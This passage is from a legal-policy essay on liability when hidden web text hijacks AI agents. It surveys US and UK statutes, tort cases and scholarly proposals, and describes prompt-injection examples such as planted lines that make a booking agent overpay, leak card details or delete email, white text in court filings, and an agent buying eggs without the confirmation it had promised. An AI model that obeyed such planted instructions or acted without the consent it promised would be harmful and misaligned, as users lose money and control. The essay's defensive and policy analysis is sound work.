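The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, visitors that hide from websites what they are. It defines a bot broadly enough to include an AI agent booking a single room. A "stealth bot" is one that does not disclose its identity and purpose in advance, including what it will do with the page's content. The bill would prohibit using a stealth bot in a way reasonably likely to burden a site's technical or commercial operation. It would also prohibit intentionally disguising a bot as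 a human user in connection with generative AI. The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and states could also sue.

Three representatives introduced the bill in July 2026. AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets 'Bad Bots' That Scrape Websites Without Permission* attributes it to the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group whose members object to AI companies copying their articles. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version on November 18, backed by 131 organizations (News/Media Alliance, *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill*, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. New York's version, which covers only news sites and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day, passed in June, but the governor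 had not signed it by mid-October.

Websites would benefit from knowing which visitors are agents. The office of Valerie Foushee (2026), one of the House sponsors, argues that disguised crawlers make it harder to tell legitimate automation from malicious activity. A booking site could send a declared agent a page without banners or guest reviews, and track agents' cancellations and refunds separately. It could also block agents, as United Airlines has decided to do, though that might not benefit the agents' users.

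Critics of the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act mostly worry about how it would affect other people who use bots. *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that used automated collection to analyse more than 31,000 financial disclosures by government officials. *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots* (Daly and Noble, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, makes a similar case. *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, by the lawyer Brown (2026), notes that the debate often overstates the bill's reach, because the first prohibition applies only where harm is likely. The second prohibition applies whether or not harm is likely.

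That second prohibition could hinder the inspectors that a rule on agent-directed content would need. An inspector's software has to load a page as both a person and an agent would see it, and it will probably use a language model to judge the differences. The software may break the law if it poses as a human visitor, but if it identifies itself and its purpose, a dishonest site operator can send it a compliant page. Brown describes the same problem for researchers who study whether shops charge different customers different prices. The bill should include an exception for research and security testing, which it currently lacks.

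Disclosure could also endanger the agents. Franklin and colleagues warned that identification would help a site aim a trap at an agent, and the bill would require agents to disclose more than a name. A site that knows an agent's purpose can tailor its text to the task, and some of the attackers Villa and Tan defend against have worked out the task. An honest site could use the same information to charge more when an agent's user needs a room tonight. If lawmakers want agents to identify themselves, they could require only proof that a company is accountable for the agent, and let the agent withhold its model and task. In return, they could require sites to offer declared agents the same prices and terms as people.

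A second bill is closer to that idea. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for organizations with agents operating on their networks. The standards would cover keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who built and runs each one, detecting prompt injection and revoking an agent's access, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office. NIST would have a year to write them. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would press federal contractors to comply (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*).

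The bill places no duty on whoever writes the hidden line, and it would help the traveller only if the company running her agent chose to follow the standards. Its supporters include Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, and both could profit from the demand it creates. It too had not become law by early December. Sabin notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress, so it will probably have to be reintroduced in January. NIST could write much of the same guidance now, since voluntary standards don't need a new law.

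## Liability of those who place or host the content

Neither the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act nor the Stop Rogue AI Act would make someone who hides text in a web page liable for what an agent does after reading it. If the text leads a traveller's agent to book the wrong suite, the traveller has to rely on older law, which judges and legislatures mostly developed with human victims in mind.

### When a distracted driver crashes

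To win a negligence suit, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. Plaintiffs who blame a crash on a roadside distraction tend to lose because they fail to show a duty.

*McCray v. Myers* (1993), decided by the Florida District Court of Appeal, is about the closest case to a billboard suit. An employee of the cigarette company Philip Morris had put a Marlboro sign on a strip of public land in front of a food store in Jacksonville. In 1987 a driver turning left saw the sign, remembered that he wanted cigarettes, kept looking at it and hit a motorcyclist, who lost a leg. The motorcyclist sued the owners of the land behind the sign, who had the grass around the sign mowed. The court ruled for the owners. It reasoned that they could foresee only that the sign would attract a customer, and that if this created a duty,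 people could be sued over the "home for sale" signs in front of their houses.

The court added that the sign was not the proximate cause of the crash, meaning a cause close enough to the injury to justify liability. Another person's carelessness can break the chain of causation between an act and an injury, especially if nobody had reason to expect it. The motorcyclist had also sued Philip Morris, but that claim was not part of the appeal. The ruling therefore protects the sign's host but does not settle whether whoever placed it is liable.

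In *Lompoc Unified School Dist. v. Superior Court (Ellison)* (1993), a driver looking at a football game or its spectators hit a cyclist, who sued the school district for cutting back a hedge that had once hidden the field. The California Court of Appeal found that the district had no duty to screen the field, because drivers constantly pass billboards, Christmas displays and low-flying aircraft and have their own duty to watch the road. It followed rulings from other states, including one about a helicopter landing in a park and another about a service-station employee who whistled and shouted at traffic.

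Courts are less forgiving when someone blocks a driver's view. The Florida court distinguished an earlier case in which a landowner's neglected property had allegedly hidden a stop sign. A careful driver can ignore a cigarette advertisement but can't obey a hidden stop sign. Indiana requires landowners to take reasonable care to protect passing travellers from "unreasonable risks" that the landowners create (Indiana Courts, 2026). Ohio limits the duty to hazards that affect ordinary travel on the road. In *Snay v. Burr* (2021), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a landowner owed no duty to a driver who left the road and struck a mailbox that did not affect traffic.

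The hotel's banner is like the Marlboro sign, and a page that conceals a cancellation fee is more like the overgrown property. But in the distraction cases, courts assume that the driver has a legal duty to pay attention and that the victim can sue the driver. An agent has no legal duties and no money, so a court that blamed "the driver" would have to choose among the user, the deployer and the agent maker.

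### Urging someone to act

The result changes when the defendant tells people what to do. In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station broadcast the movements of a disc jockey in a red car and offered cash to the first listener who found him and met a condition. Two teenagers chased him at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court unanimously upheld a $300,000 verdict against the station.

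The station argued that it was entitled to assume other people would drive carefully. The court replied that a defendant cannot rely on this assumption when its own conduct makes carelessness likely. It also rejected a comparison with shops that advertise goods "while they last", because the contest directly rewarded racing, whereas the rush to a sale is a side effect of limited stock.

The hotel's hidden line is more like the contest than the Marlboro sign. Whoever wrote it wanted the agent to disregard the traveller's wishes, and so can hardly argue that the agent's obedience was an unexpected event that broke the chain of causation.

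Liability can also depend on what the sender of a message knows. In *Kubert v. Best* (2013), a 17-year-old texted a friend who was driving. He replied, crossed the centre line and hit a couple on a motorcycle, each of whom lost a leg. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division held that someone who texts a driver owes a duty to other road users only if she knows, or has special reason to know, that he will read the message while driving. Sending a message that some unidentified driver might read does not create this duty. The couple lost because they could not prove that the sender had the required knowledge.

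Texas courts have refused to go even that far. A Dallas appeals court held that only passengers, and perhaps people close by, such as those in the next car, have a duty not to distract a driver, according to Dallas Appellate Blog (2022). In June 2026 another Texas court dismissed a suit against a woman accused of having phone sex with a trucker before a fatal crash, as CDLLife's *Texas court says woman can't be sued for distracting trucker* reports. The court held that remote callers owe the public no duty to control a driver's conduct.

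New Jersey's test would be easier to meet on the web. Someone who places content there doesn't know whose agent will open the page, but he knows the agent will read it, because agents are made to read pages. He may not know whether the agent will obey. If he has tried the wording on popular models, though, he knows the likely answer, and his test records could be the best evidence against him. A hotel that writes a lively description without knowing how models respond to it has a much better defence.

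Negligence law would seldom help a traveller who overpaid for a room. US courts generally refuse to make a careless stranger pay for a purely financial loss, and California's highest court confirmed this in 2019 when it rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a gas leak. The traveller would need to prove something worse than carelessness, such as fraud. This rule would not block a claim by someone injured by a robot car that obeyed a misleading sign.

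### Entering a computer through someone else's agent

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. Several of its offences require accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed to use that part of the database, and his reasons for using it did not matter.

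In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student article in the Cornell Policy Review, Khanna points out that someone who places content on the web can attack an agent's user without anyone accessing anything they are barred from. The attacker writes on his own page, and the agent reads it and then opens the user's mailbox with the user's permission.

A Ninth Circuit ruling from August 2026 strengthens this defence. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon from a user's account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, and Amazon complained that Comet's did not. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that in March a trial judge found that Amazon would probably win under the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*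 (2026), the court's view was that Perplexity does not itself "access" Amazon's site, even if its users do. The court also urged caution in stretching a criminal law against hacking to cover new technology.

According to the law firm Shumaker, Perplexity's assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to the company's servers, which reply with directions for navigating Amazon. If supplying directions throughout a visit doesn't count as accessing the site, supplying a single sentence, as the stranger did, seems even less likely to count as accessing the traveller's mailbox.

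The stranger's case is weaker in one respect, because the user asked for Perplexity's directions but not for his. Federal criminal law also treats anyone who wilfully causes another to do something as if he had done it himself. The thief could not lawfully open the traveller's mailbox, so a prosecutor could argue that he commits the offence when he makes her agent open it.

SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form, offers some support. Khanna cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who considers it unauthorized access because it defeats the purpose for which the site accepts input. But that attacker types into the victim's system, whereas someone who places content for AI agents may edit only his own page.

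Khanna wants Congress to extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone compels a system to act outside its user's objectives. This would close the gap but could cover too much. An agent that follows the spa offer also acts outside its user's objectives, and whether the spa's owner is a criminal shouldn't depend on how a court reads "compelled". It would be safer to cover only people who knowingly use an agent to obtain data they could not lawfully open themselves.

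### Sending a command that causes damage

Another clause of the CFAA does not require access. It punishes anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, highlights the clause because many attacks on AI do not require breaking into a system.

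Khanna questions whether an ordinary sentence fits the list. This seems a small obstacle, since a sentence is surely "information" even if it is not a command. It also does not matter much that the agent has to fetch the web page. According to *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), courts have generally accepted that a transmission can occur through a physical medium such as a USB stick, which someone also has to use.

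Damage is harder to prove. Under the Act, it means making data, programs, systems or other information less intact or less available. A line that makes an agent delete its user's email easily fits this definition. A line that makes the agent repeat a word endlessly might also fit, because *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* lists floods of email that overwhelm a system as an example of damage. A line that makes the agent book an expensive suite is harder to fit, because it costs the traveller money but leaves every computer working as well as before.

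*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) suggested that prosecutors could treat a bank's financial loss as damage, although this is hard to reconcile with the definition of damage. It also argued that showing an altered image to a driverless car transmits code that damages the car. By that reasoning, placing a misleading roadside sign could be a computer crime. An article on Lawfare likewise argues that manipulating an AI system can be a cybercrime, but accepts that free speech or security research may justify some manipulation.

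The damage clause also requires intent to cause damage, which excludes most careless writers. Private plaintiffs usually must show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, so a traveller with one bad booking could not sue under it.

### Fraud, in the United States and Britain

The federal wire fraud statute fits theft better. It covers schemes to obtain money or property through a material falsehood sent over interstate wires, including the internet, and carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors need not prove that anyone entered a computer, or even that the scheme worked.

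A scheme to deceive an AI agent is still aimed at a person's money, though a defendant might argue that he lied only to a machine. Programs already stand between fraudsters and victims in other markets. In *United States v. Chanu* (2022), the Seventh Circuit upheld the wire-fraud convictions of two precious-metals traders who had used an electronic exchange, where programs do much of the trading, to place orders they meant to cancel.

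The need for a falsehood is a more serious limit. An instruction such as "book this hotel now" asserts nothing, so it isn't a lie in the way that "the user has approved this hotel" is. A prosecutor would have to argue that styling the instruction as a user's message falsely implies that the user wrote it. The table shows how well each federal offence fits four things that a hidden line might make an agent do.

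| Result | Unauthorized access | Damage to a computer | Wire fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books a suite after a false claim that the user approved it | Poor fit | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Sends card details to a thief | Disputed | Doubtful, since the data remain intact | Good fit if the thief used a lie |
| Deletes the user's email | Disputed | Good fit | Poor fit without a plan to obtain money or property |
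| Writes a story about a unicorn | Poor fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |

The wire fraud statute also leaves enforcement to prosecutors and gives victims no right to sue. The traveller would have to bring an ordinary fraud claim under state law against someone she may be unable to find.

The British Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access that one knows is unauthorized. This wording fits better than the American phrase "accesses a computer" when someone places content that makes an agent open a mailbox. A separate offence covers unauthorized acts that impair a computer, and recklessness is enough.

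Someone who places content for agents might argue that anyone who sends an agent onto the web consents to its reading what is there. The High Court rejected a similar argument in *DPP v. Lennon* (2006), about a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails. The court held that the owner of a mail server consents to receive ordinary email, but not email sent to disrupt the server. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 also removes most of the doubt about whether lying to a machine can be fraud, because a false representation counts if someone submits it to a system designed to respond to communications, with or without human involvement.

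### Elliott and the suits over prompt injection

Unlike the cases above, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* dealt with a planted instruction, in this case white text in court filings. But the Connecticut decision, issued on August 6, 2026, rests on rules that apply only to litigants. According to Bush and Gray, Judge Spader found that Elliott had violated two sections of Connecticut's court rules, the Practice Book, that require people who sign filings to certify their good faith. He also relied on the court's inherent authority. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that he compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, meaning a private message to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer.

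The decision settles little else. As Berman notes, it is an unpublished trial-court ruling. It arose when the court ordered Elliott to explain himself, not from a claim by someone he had harmed. Spader cited a Brazilian case, but only as an illustration. The author of a web page does not sign a certificate of good faith, and a sanction requiring a litigant to file on paper would not compensate anyone.

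Bush and Gray recount in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500) in May 2026 for white text telling an AI system to contest their petition only superficially. The court's AI tool had detected and blocked the text, but the judge held that the lawyers breached their duty when they inserted the command, whether or not it worked. That makes sense for lawyers, who owe duties to the court, but a person suing over a web page would normally have to show a loss.

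Companies have also begun to sue over prompt injection. In June 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical information service, accused its competitor Doximity of stealing trade secrets by asking OpenEvidence's AI system questions such as what its rules were. Doximity replied that the answers could not be secret if anyone could get them by asking. OpenEvidence then dropped the trade-secret claim and relied instead on unauthorized access and business torts. The parties paused the case for mediation. Doximity had allegedly typed its questions straight into the system, so even a final ruling might offer little guidance on liability for instructions on a web page.

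Trade-secret law avoids the CFAA's main difficulty because it doesn't require a break-in. It prohibits obtaining secrets by "improper means", which include misrepresentation. In *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), the Fifth Circuit held that photographing a half-built chemical plant from the air was improper even though the aircraft never trespassed. A business whose agent obeys a hidden instruction to send its customer list to a rival could use the same reasoning. It would not help the traveller, whose card number is private but not a trade secret.

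### Deceiving the buyer's agent

If a real hotel planted the line, consumer law may be more useful than criminal law. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. When an agent repeats a hotel's false claim to its user, the hotel has misled a consumer through an intermediary. But if the agent books the room without telling the user anything, the hotel can argue that no consumer believed anything false.

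The ban on unfair practices avoids this argument. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding of unfairness against a website that let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the accounts. The account holders had never dealt with the site, so it had not deceived them, but they still lost money.

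A hidden line has no benefit to weigh against the harm. The hotel's best defence would be that the traveller could have avoided the loss by requiring her agent to ask before paying. That argument may become more convincing as such settings become standard, but accepting it now would reward the hotel for finding the users with the weakest protection. Even if the agency won, the traveller might not get her money back. Only the agency can enforce the Act, and it has had more difficulty recovering money for victims since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Many state consumer laws, however, let buyers sue.

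The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading practices that are likely to make an average consumer make a purchasing decision she would not otherwise have made. An AI agent is not a consumer, and courts define the average consumer as a reasonably observant person. A trader might therefore argue that the directive doesn't cover text that only software reads.

The better reading is that the purchase is still the traveller's decision, carried out with a tool, because she pays for the room and is bound by the contract. Otherwise a trader could escape the directive by moving a lie from the visible page to its code. EU legislators could remove the doubt with a sentence like the one in Britain's Fraud Act. For the traveller, the directive has an advantage over the American statute, because member states must give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such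 as compensation or ending the contract. But it applies only to traders, so it would not cover a guest who plants a line in a review as a prank.

### Sites that set traps for scrapers

Many people who plant instructions are defending their own sites, as the counts of planted instructions showed. A publisher that misleads a company copying its articles is like a landowner guarding against trespassers, and courts have long limited what landowners may do to keep trespassers out.

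In *Bird v. Holbrook* (1828), an English gardener who had lost valuable tulips to thieves set a spring gun, which fires when someone touches a wire. He put up no warning because he wanted to catch the thief. A young man climbed the wall in daylight to retrieve a neighbour's peahen, and the gun shot him in the knee. The court held the gardener liable. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple tired of break-ins at an empty farmhouse wired a shotgun to a bedroom door. It badly injured a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld an award of $30,000. The couple had posted "no trespassing" signs, but nobody may use deadly force merely to protect property.

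A "do not train on this content" notice is like a "no trespassing" sign and should carry no liability. An instruction that only makes an agent stop resembles a locked gate. Researchers at the security company Tracebit put such instructions next to passwords and other secrets stored on Amazon's cloud service, according to a news report quoted at Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The text is a request for something that the attacking model's safety rules forbid, so the model refuses to continue. Someone who sends an agent to steal passwords has no good claim to have it finish the theft.

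An instruction to delete the visitor's files or send the site money is closer to the spring gun. It causes harm beyond the site, and a traveller's agent may read it instead of a scraper's, much as the gardener's gun hit a man looking for a peahen. The CFAA's damage clause has no exception for site owners who retaliate.

Instructions telling an agent to return random numbers are harder to judge. They spoil only the data a scraper takes, but they could also mislead a person whose agent is checking a price. The trap cases don't settle this, because they concern bodily injury, and the law protects people's safety far more strongly than their data. A reasonable rule would let site owners warn an agent, refuse it or end its visit, but hold them liable if they knowingly make it harm its user. The warning should be readable by agents, since the user may never see the page.

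### What hosts owe, and what notice should change

If the hidden line is in a guest's review, the guest may be impossible to find, and the traveller will seek compensation from the booking site. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally blocks such claims, because under it a website may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It doesn't prevent federal prosecutions or cover content that the host helped to create. Most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found came from the sites' own operators, whom Section 230 doesn't protect.

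Courts distinguish a site's own content from what its users write. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit refused a flat-sharing site immunity for a questionnaire that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation, but granted it for what users wrote in an open comments box. A booking site is likewise responsible for the insurance it preselects and for its own "Overall Pick" badge, but not for a guest's review. Advertising networks can lose protection by taking part in deception. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), the Second Circuit held a network liable after it had recruited marketers who used fake news sites and had told some of those marketers what to change.

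Summaries written by the host's own AI will be harder to classify. If the booking site's software condenses a hundred reviews into one paragraph and repeats the planted instruction, the traveller's agent reads words that the site produced. A court could call the software a neutral tool or treat the summary as the site's own text. The second view seems better when the summary adds something that no guest wrote, such as a recommendation from the site.

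An American host takes on little extra liability when someone tells it about harmful content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man complained repeatedly about anonymous posts that falsely linked him to offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing. The Fourth Circuit held that the company was immune even after his complaints, because making hosts liable once they were notified would encourage them to delete anything that anyone objected to.

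Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, a host is not liable for what its users post until it knows that the content is illegal or, in claims for damages, knows facts that make this apparent. It must then quickly remove or block the content. A sufficiently precise notice can give the host this knowledge, but the host has no general duty to search its site. A marketplace can also lose its protection from liability under consumer law if it presents a trader's offer in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the offer came from the marketplace. The Act does not define which content is illegal, so if it is unclear whether consumer or criminal law covers a hidden line of text, it is also unclear whether the host must remove it.

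Roadside law applies the same idea cautiously, giving more weight to knowledge of a specific hazard than to knowledge that a sign exists. The landowners in the Marlboro case knew about the sign but owed no duty, because an ordinary advertisement posed no unusual danger. The Florida District Court of Appeal distinguished the case of a drive-in cinema, whose owner could be liable for a crash at its entrance because the owner knew that traffic had built up dangerously there many times.

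Congress could adopt that distinction for instructions falsely presented as having a user's authority. The worry in *Zeran* is weaker here than for defamation, because a host can check the page's code in minutes without investigating whether an accusation is true. A valid notice should identify the exact text and its location, and explain how the text is passed off as the user's or would cause a loss. The host would be liable only for losses that occur after it has had a reasonable time to act.

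Rivals would send false notices, as they already do in copyright disputes, so the reviewer should have a chance to reply, and sending a knowingly false notice should carry a penalty. The host could remove only the planted instruction and leave the guest's opinion of the hotel in place.

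## Liability of agent makers, deployers and users

Drivers have a duty to watch the road whatever the signs show, but the user of an AI agent usually isn't watching what the agent reads. A traveller, for example, may have an agent book her hotel so that she doesn't have to read hotel pages herself. If hidden text on one of those pages costs her money and nobody can find out who placed it, a court has to decide whether she, the deployer or the agent maker had a duty like the driver's.

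Britain has already decided who is responsible for how a car drives while it is driving itself. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, it is a company the government has authorised for the purpose, not the person in the driving seat. A 2018 act makes the insurer pay the victims of a self-driving car and then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. Booking agents fall under older, more general rules.

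The traveller is a poor match for the driver in the roadside analogy, because she never sees the page and couldn't have read the white text even if she had looked. She controls how much the agent may spend and whether it may open her mailbox, so any duty she has should probably concern those settings.

Under AB 316, a 2025 California law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability merely because the system acted autonomously (Yao 2026, *Acting with AI*). The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else caused the harm.

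### Negligence

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) writes that courts typically recognise software developers' duties to make their software reliable and to give users adequate instructions. Deployers have no general duty of this kind. Their duties depend on their relationship with the victim, although anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury must take reasonable care.

To decide how much care is enough, American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if

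*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the loss if the accident happens.

Some scholars think negligence law can't handle AI because nobody can foresee what an agent will do. Herbosch replies that a defendant only has to foresee the type of harm. That seems right for planted instructions, because every agent maker knows that a sentence in a review might fool its agent, even if it can't predict which sentence or which review.

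Causation is harder to prove because even a well-built agent sometimes makes mistakes. The traveller would have to show that better precautions would more likely than not have prevented her loss. Herbosch suggests shifting the burden of proof to the companies, which would also encourage them to keep good logs. Unlike a car crash, a booking can be replayed if the deployer has saved the page and the maker still has the old model. An expert can add the missing safeguard, run the booking many times and see how often the agent resists.

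### Product liability

Someone harmed by a defective product can sue its maker without having a contract with it. In American law, the maker is strictly liable (liable however careful it was) for a manufacturing defect, where an item differs from its intended design. Most complaints about an agent would instead concern the design itself, and the plaintiff would usually have to show that the maker did not adopt a reasonable and safer alternative. The dispute would then again be about how much care was reasonable.

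Herbosch would change this by treating inadequate training as a manufacturing defect, so that strict liability applied more often. The category fits AI models awkwardly, because a court can compare one bad bottle with the thousands of good ones from the same factory, but every copy of a model has the same training.

A bigger obstacle for the traveller is that American product liability consistently excludes purely financial loss, as Herbosch notes. If a self-driving car obeys a misleading sign and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian could bring a product liability claim against the car's maker, but a traveller whose agent books the wrong suite could not bring one against the agent's maker. Courts have also not settled whether an agent that runs on its maker's own servers is a product at all, since they have sometimes treated software as a service.

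### When an agent binds its user

If the traveller had sent a human assistant, the law of agency would decide whether she had to honour the booking. A principal must honour what her agent does within the authority she actually gave. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, she must also honour deals that the other side reasonably believed she had authorised because of something she said or did.

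The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as its user's tool and says it cannot be a legal agent. An honest hotel can probably still hold the traveller to an ordinary booking that came through her account, because state laws on electronic transactions allow programs to make contracts even if no person reviews the terms.

Whether the traveller has to pay depends on who planted the line. If the hotel did, it knows that she never agreed, so it can't rely on apparent authority, and she can cancel the contract for fraud. If a guest planted the line in a review, the hotel did nothing wrong. The traveller may have to pay for the suite, or at least the cancellation fee, and try to recover the money from the deployer or agent maker.

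She might also ask her bank to reverse the payment. US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but it is unclear whether a charge is unauthorised when the cardholder gave her agent the card. If a customer gives someone else her debit card, that person's payments generally count as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. A bank could try to apply the same rule to AI agents.

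Deployers have tried to deny responsibility for their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. No outsider had manipulated the chatbot, but the tribunal's reasoning would also make it hard for a deployer to escape liability by blaming an agent that had been manipulated.

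### Terms that shift the loss

Much of this can change once the traveller clicks "I agree". In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) expect the terms for AI agents to resemble those for other software, which disclaim any promise that the software will work perfectly. Such terms can cap the damages she may claim or put the whole risk on her. American courts often enforce these terms but may refuse if one is grossly unfair.

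Businesses have more room to bargain. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to require agent suppliers to sign contracts covering security, logging, notice of incidents and liability. A large travel company can insist on such a contract, but its customers have to accept the terms they are offered or go elsewhere. Terms also bind only the people who accept them, so they can't take away the rights of the friend whose details were in the traveller's mailbox.

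Herbosch gives an economic reason to distrust some of these terms. Leaving a loss with someone who chose to rely on an agent makes sense if she understood the risk, because she will then be careful and favour better products. But if the maker can't predict its agent's mistakes, it can hardly explain them to her.

### How scholars would divide the loss

Herbosch would make developers strictly liable for the harm their agents cause, with two exceptions. The first is harm that results from the free and informed choice of a deployer (including a consumer who decides to use an agent). The second is harm from agents that greatly benefit people who don't pay for them, such as self-driving cars that make roads safer for everyone. In those cases, insurance schemes or subsidies should cover part of the cost. Deployers would remain liable only for negligence, but courts would hold better-informed deployers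 to a higher standard.

Yao wants courts to examine fault first, using the log of what the user asked and what the agent did. A user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent is like a client who hires an independent contractor. Such a client is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. In Yao's example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) while he slept. Yao would consider holding the maker or deployer liable if the software allowed such a deal without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent unlimited authority to pay would bear more of the loss.

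None of Yao's four cases involves planted content, but the test can be applied to it. A court would look for a logged chain of steps connecting the user's goal to the harmful act. Booking the expensive suite is an unauthorised way of doing what the traveller wanted, so the contractor comparison applies. Sending her card details to a stranger serves none of her goals. Yao compares this to an employee abandoning work for private business, and would make the developer strictly liable under product law. But in the United States, product law doesn't cover purely financial loss, so she might establish fault and still recover nothing.

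In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) warns that simply applying agency law could reward companies for failing to control their agents, because a principal is less likely to be liable for an agent he doesn't control. Yao's approach partly avoids this by treating the lack of controls as a reason to hold the maker or deployer liable. Kolt would divide losses according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. The second criterion is harder to defend, since it could make a wealthy model company pay for the carelessness of a small deployer that had removed every safeguard.

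Desai and Riedl are less worried. They argue that ordinary online commerce handles contract and liability problems better than the broad principles Kolt proposes. In one example, a historian forgets to set a price limit and her agent tries to buy a rare book for $24 million, but the bank declines the payment. For smaller mistakes, the card company can reverse a disputed payment, which is called a chargeback, and shops can refuse to deal with agents that cause too many chargebacks.

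These protections work better against absurd purchases than against well-planned theft. A bank will notice a $24 million charge for a book but may not notice a $900 charge for a hotel suite, because the card is genuine and the amount is plausible. A chargeback may also take the money from an honest hotel, and it doesn't help someone whose private data was stolen. These protections can limit many losses, but somebody still has to decide who bears the rest.

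### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Law and economics scholars often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, an idea Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The person who wrote the text that captured the agent's attention could have avoided the loss at no cost by not writing it. When nobody can find or deter that person, the same argument would place the loss on whichever of the agent's maker, deployer or user could have avoided it at the lowest cost.

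In an example with invented figures, agents make one million payments and planted content hijacks ten of them. Each hijacking costs $5,000, so the expected loss is $50,000. A confirmation step would cost the maker one cent per payment, or $10,000, and stop 90 percent of the hijackings. That would prevent $45,000 in losses, for a net gain of $35,000. A maker that leaves out the step is negligent under Hand's formula.

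That conclusion depends on how much the step bothers people. Suppose a user's time is worth $18 an hour, or half a cent per second.

| Situation | Loss prevented | Cost of the step | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation takes no time | $45,000 | $10,000 | Gain of $35,000 |
| Each confirmation takes 5 seconds | $45,000 | $35,000 | Gain of $10,000 |
| Each confirmation takes 10 seconds | $45,000 | $60,000 | Loss of $15,000 |
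| 5 seconds, but bored users catch only half the hijackings | $25,000 | $35,000 | Loss of $10,000 |
| 10 seconds, but only for the 5 percent of payments above $500 | $45,000 | $3,000 | Gain of $42,000 |
| No time, but fear of being caught deters 80 percent of hijackings | $9,000 | $10,000 | Loss of $1,000 |

Confirming every payment costs more than it saves if each confirmation takes more than seven seconds. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmations, and Desai and Riedl acknowledge that constant requests may frustrate them. Asking users to confirm only large payments solves most of the problem. A thief could respond by stealing $499 at a time, but ten such thefts would cost $4,990, a tenth of the original loss.

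Even a well-designed confirmation step can fail. OpenAI said its early Operator agent would always ask before significant actions, but Desai and Riedl recount how, with no hostile page involved, it bought a reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking.

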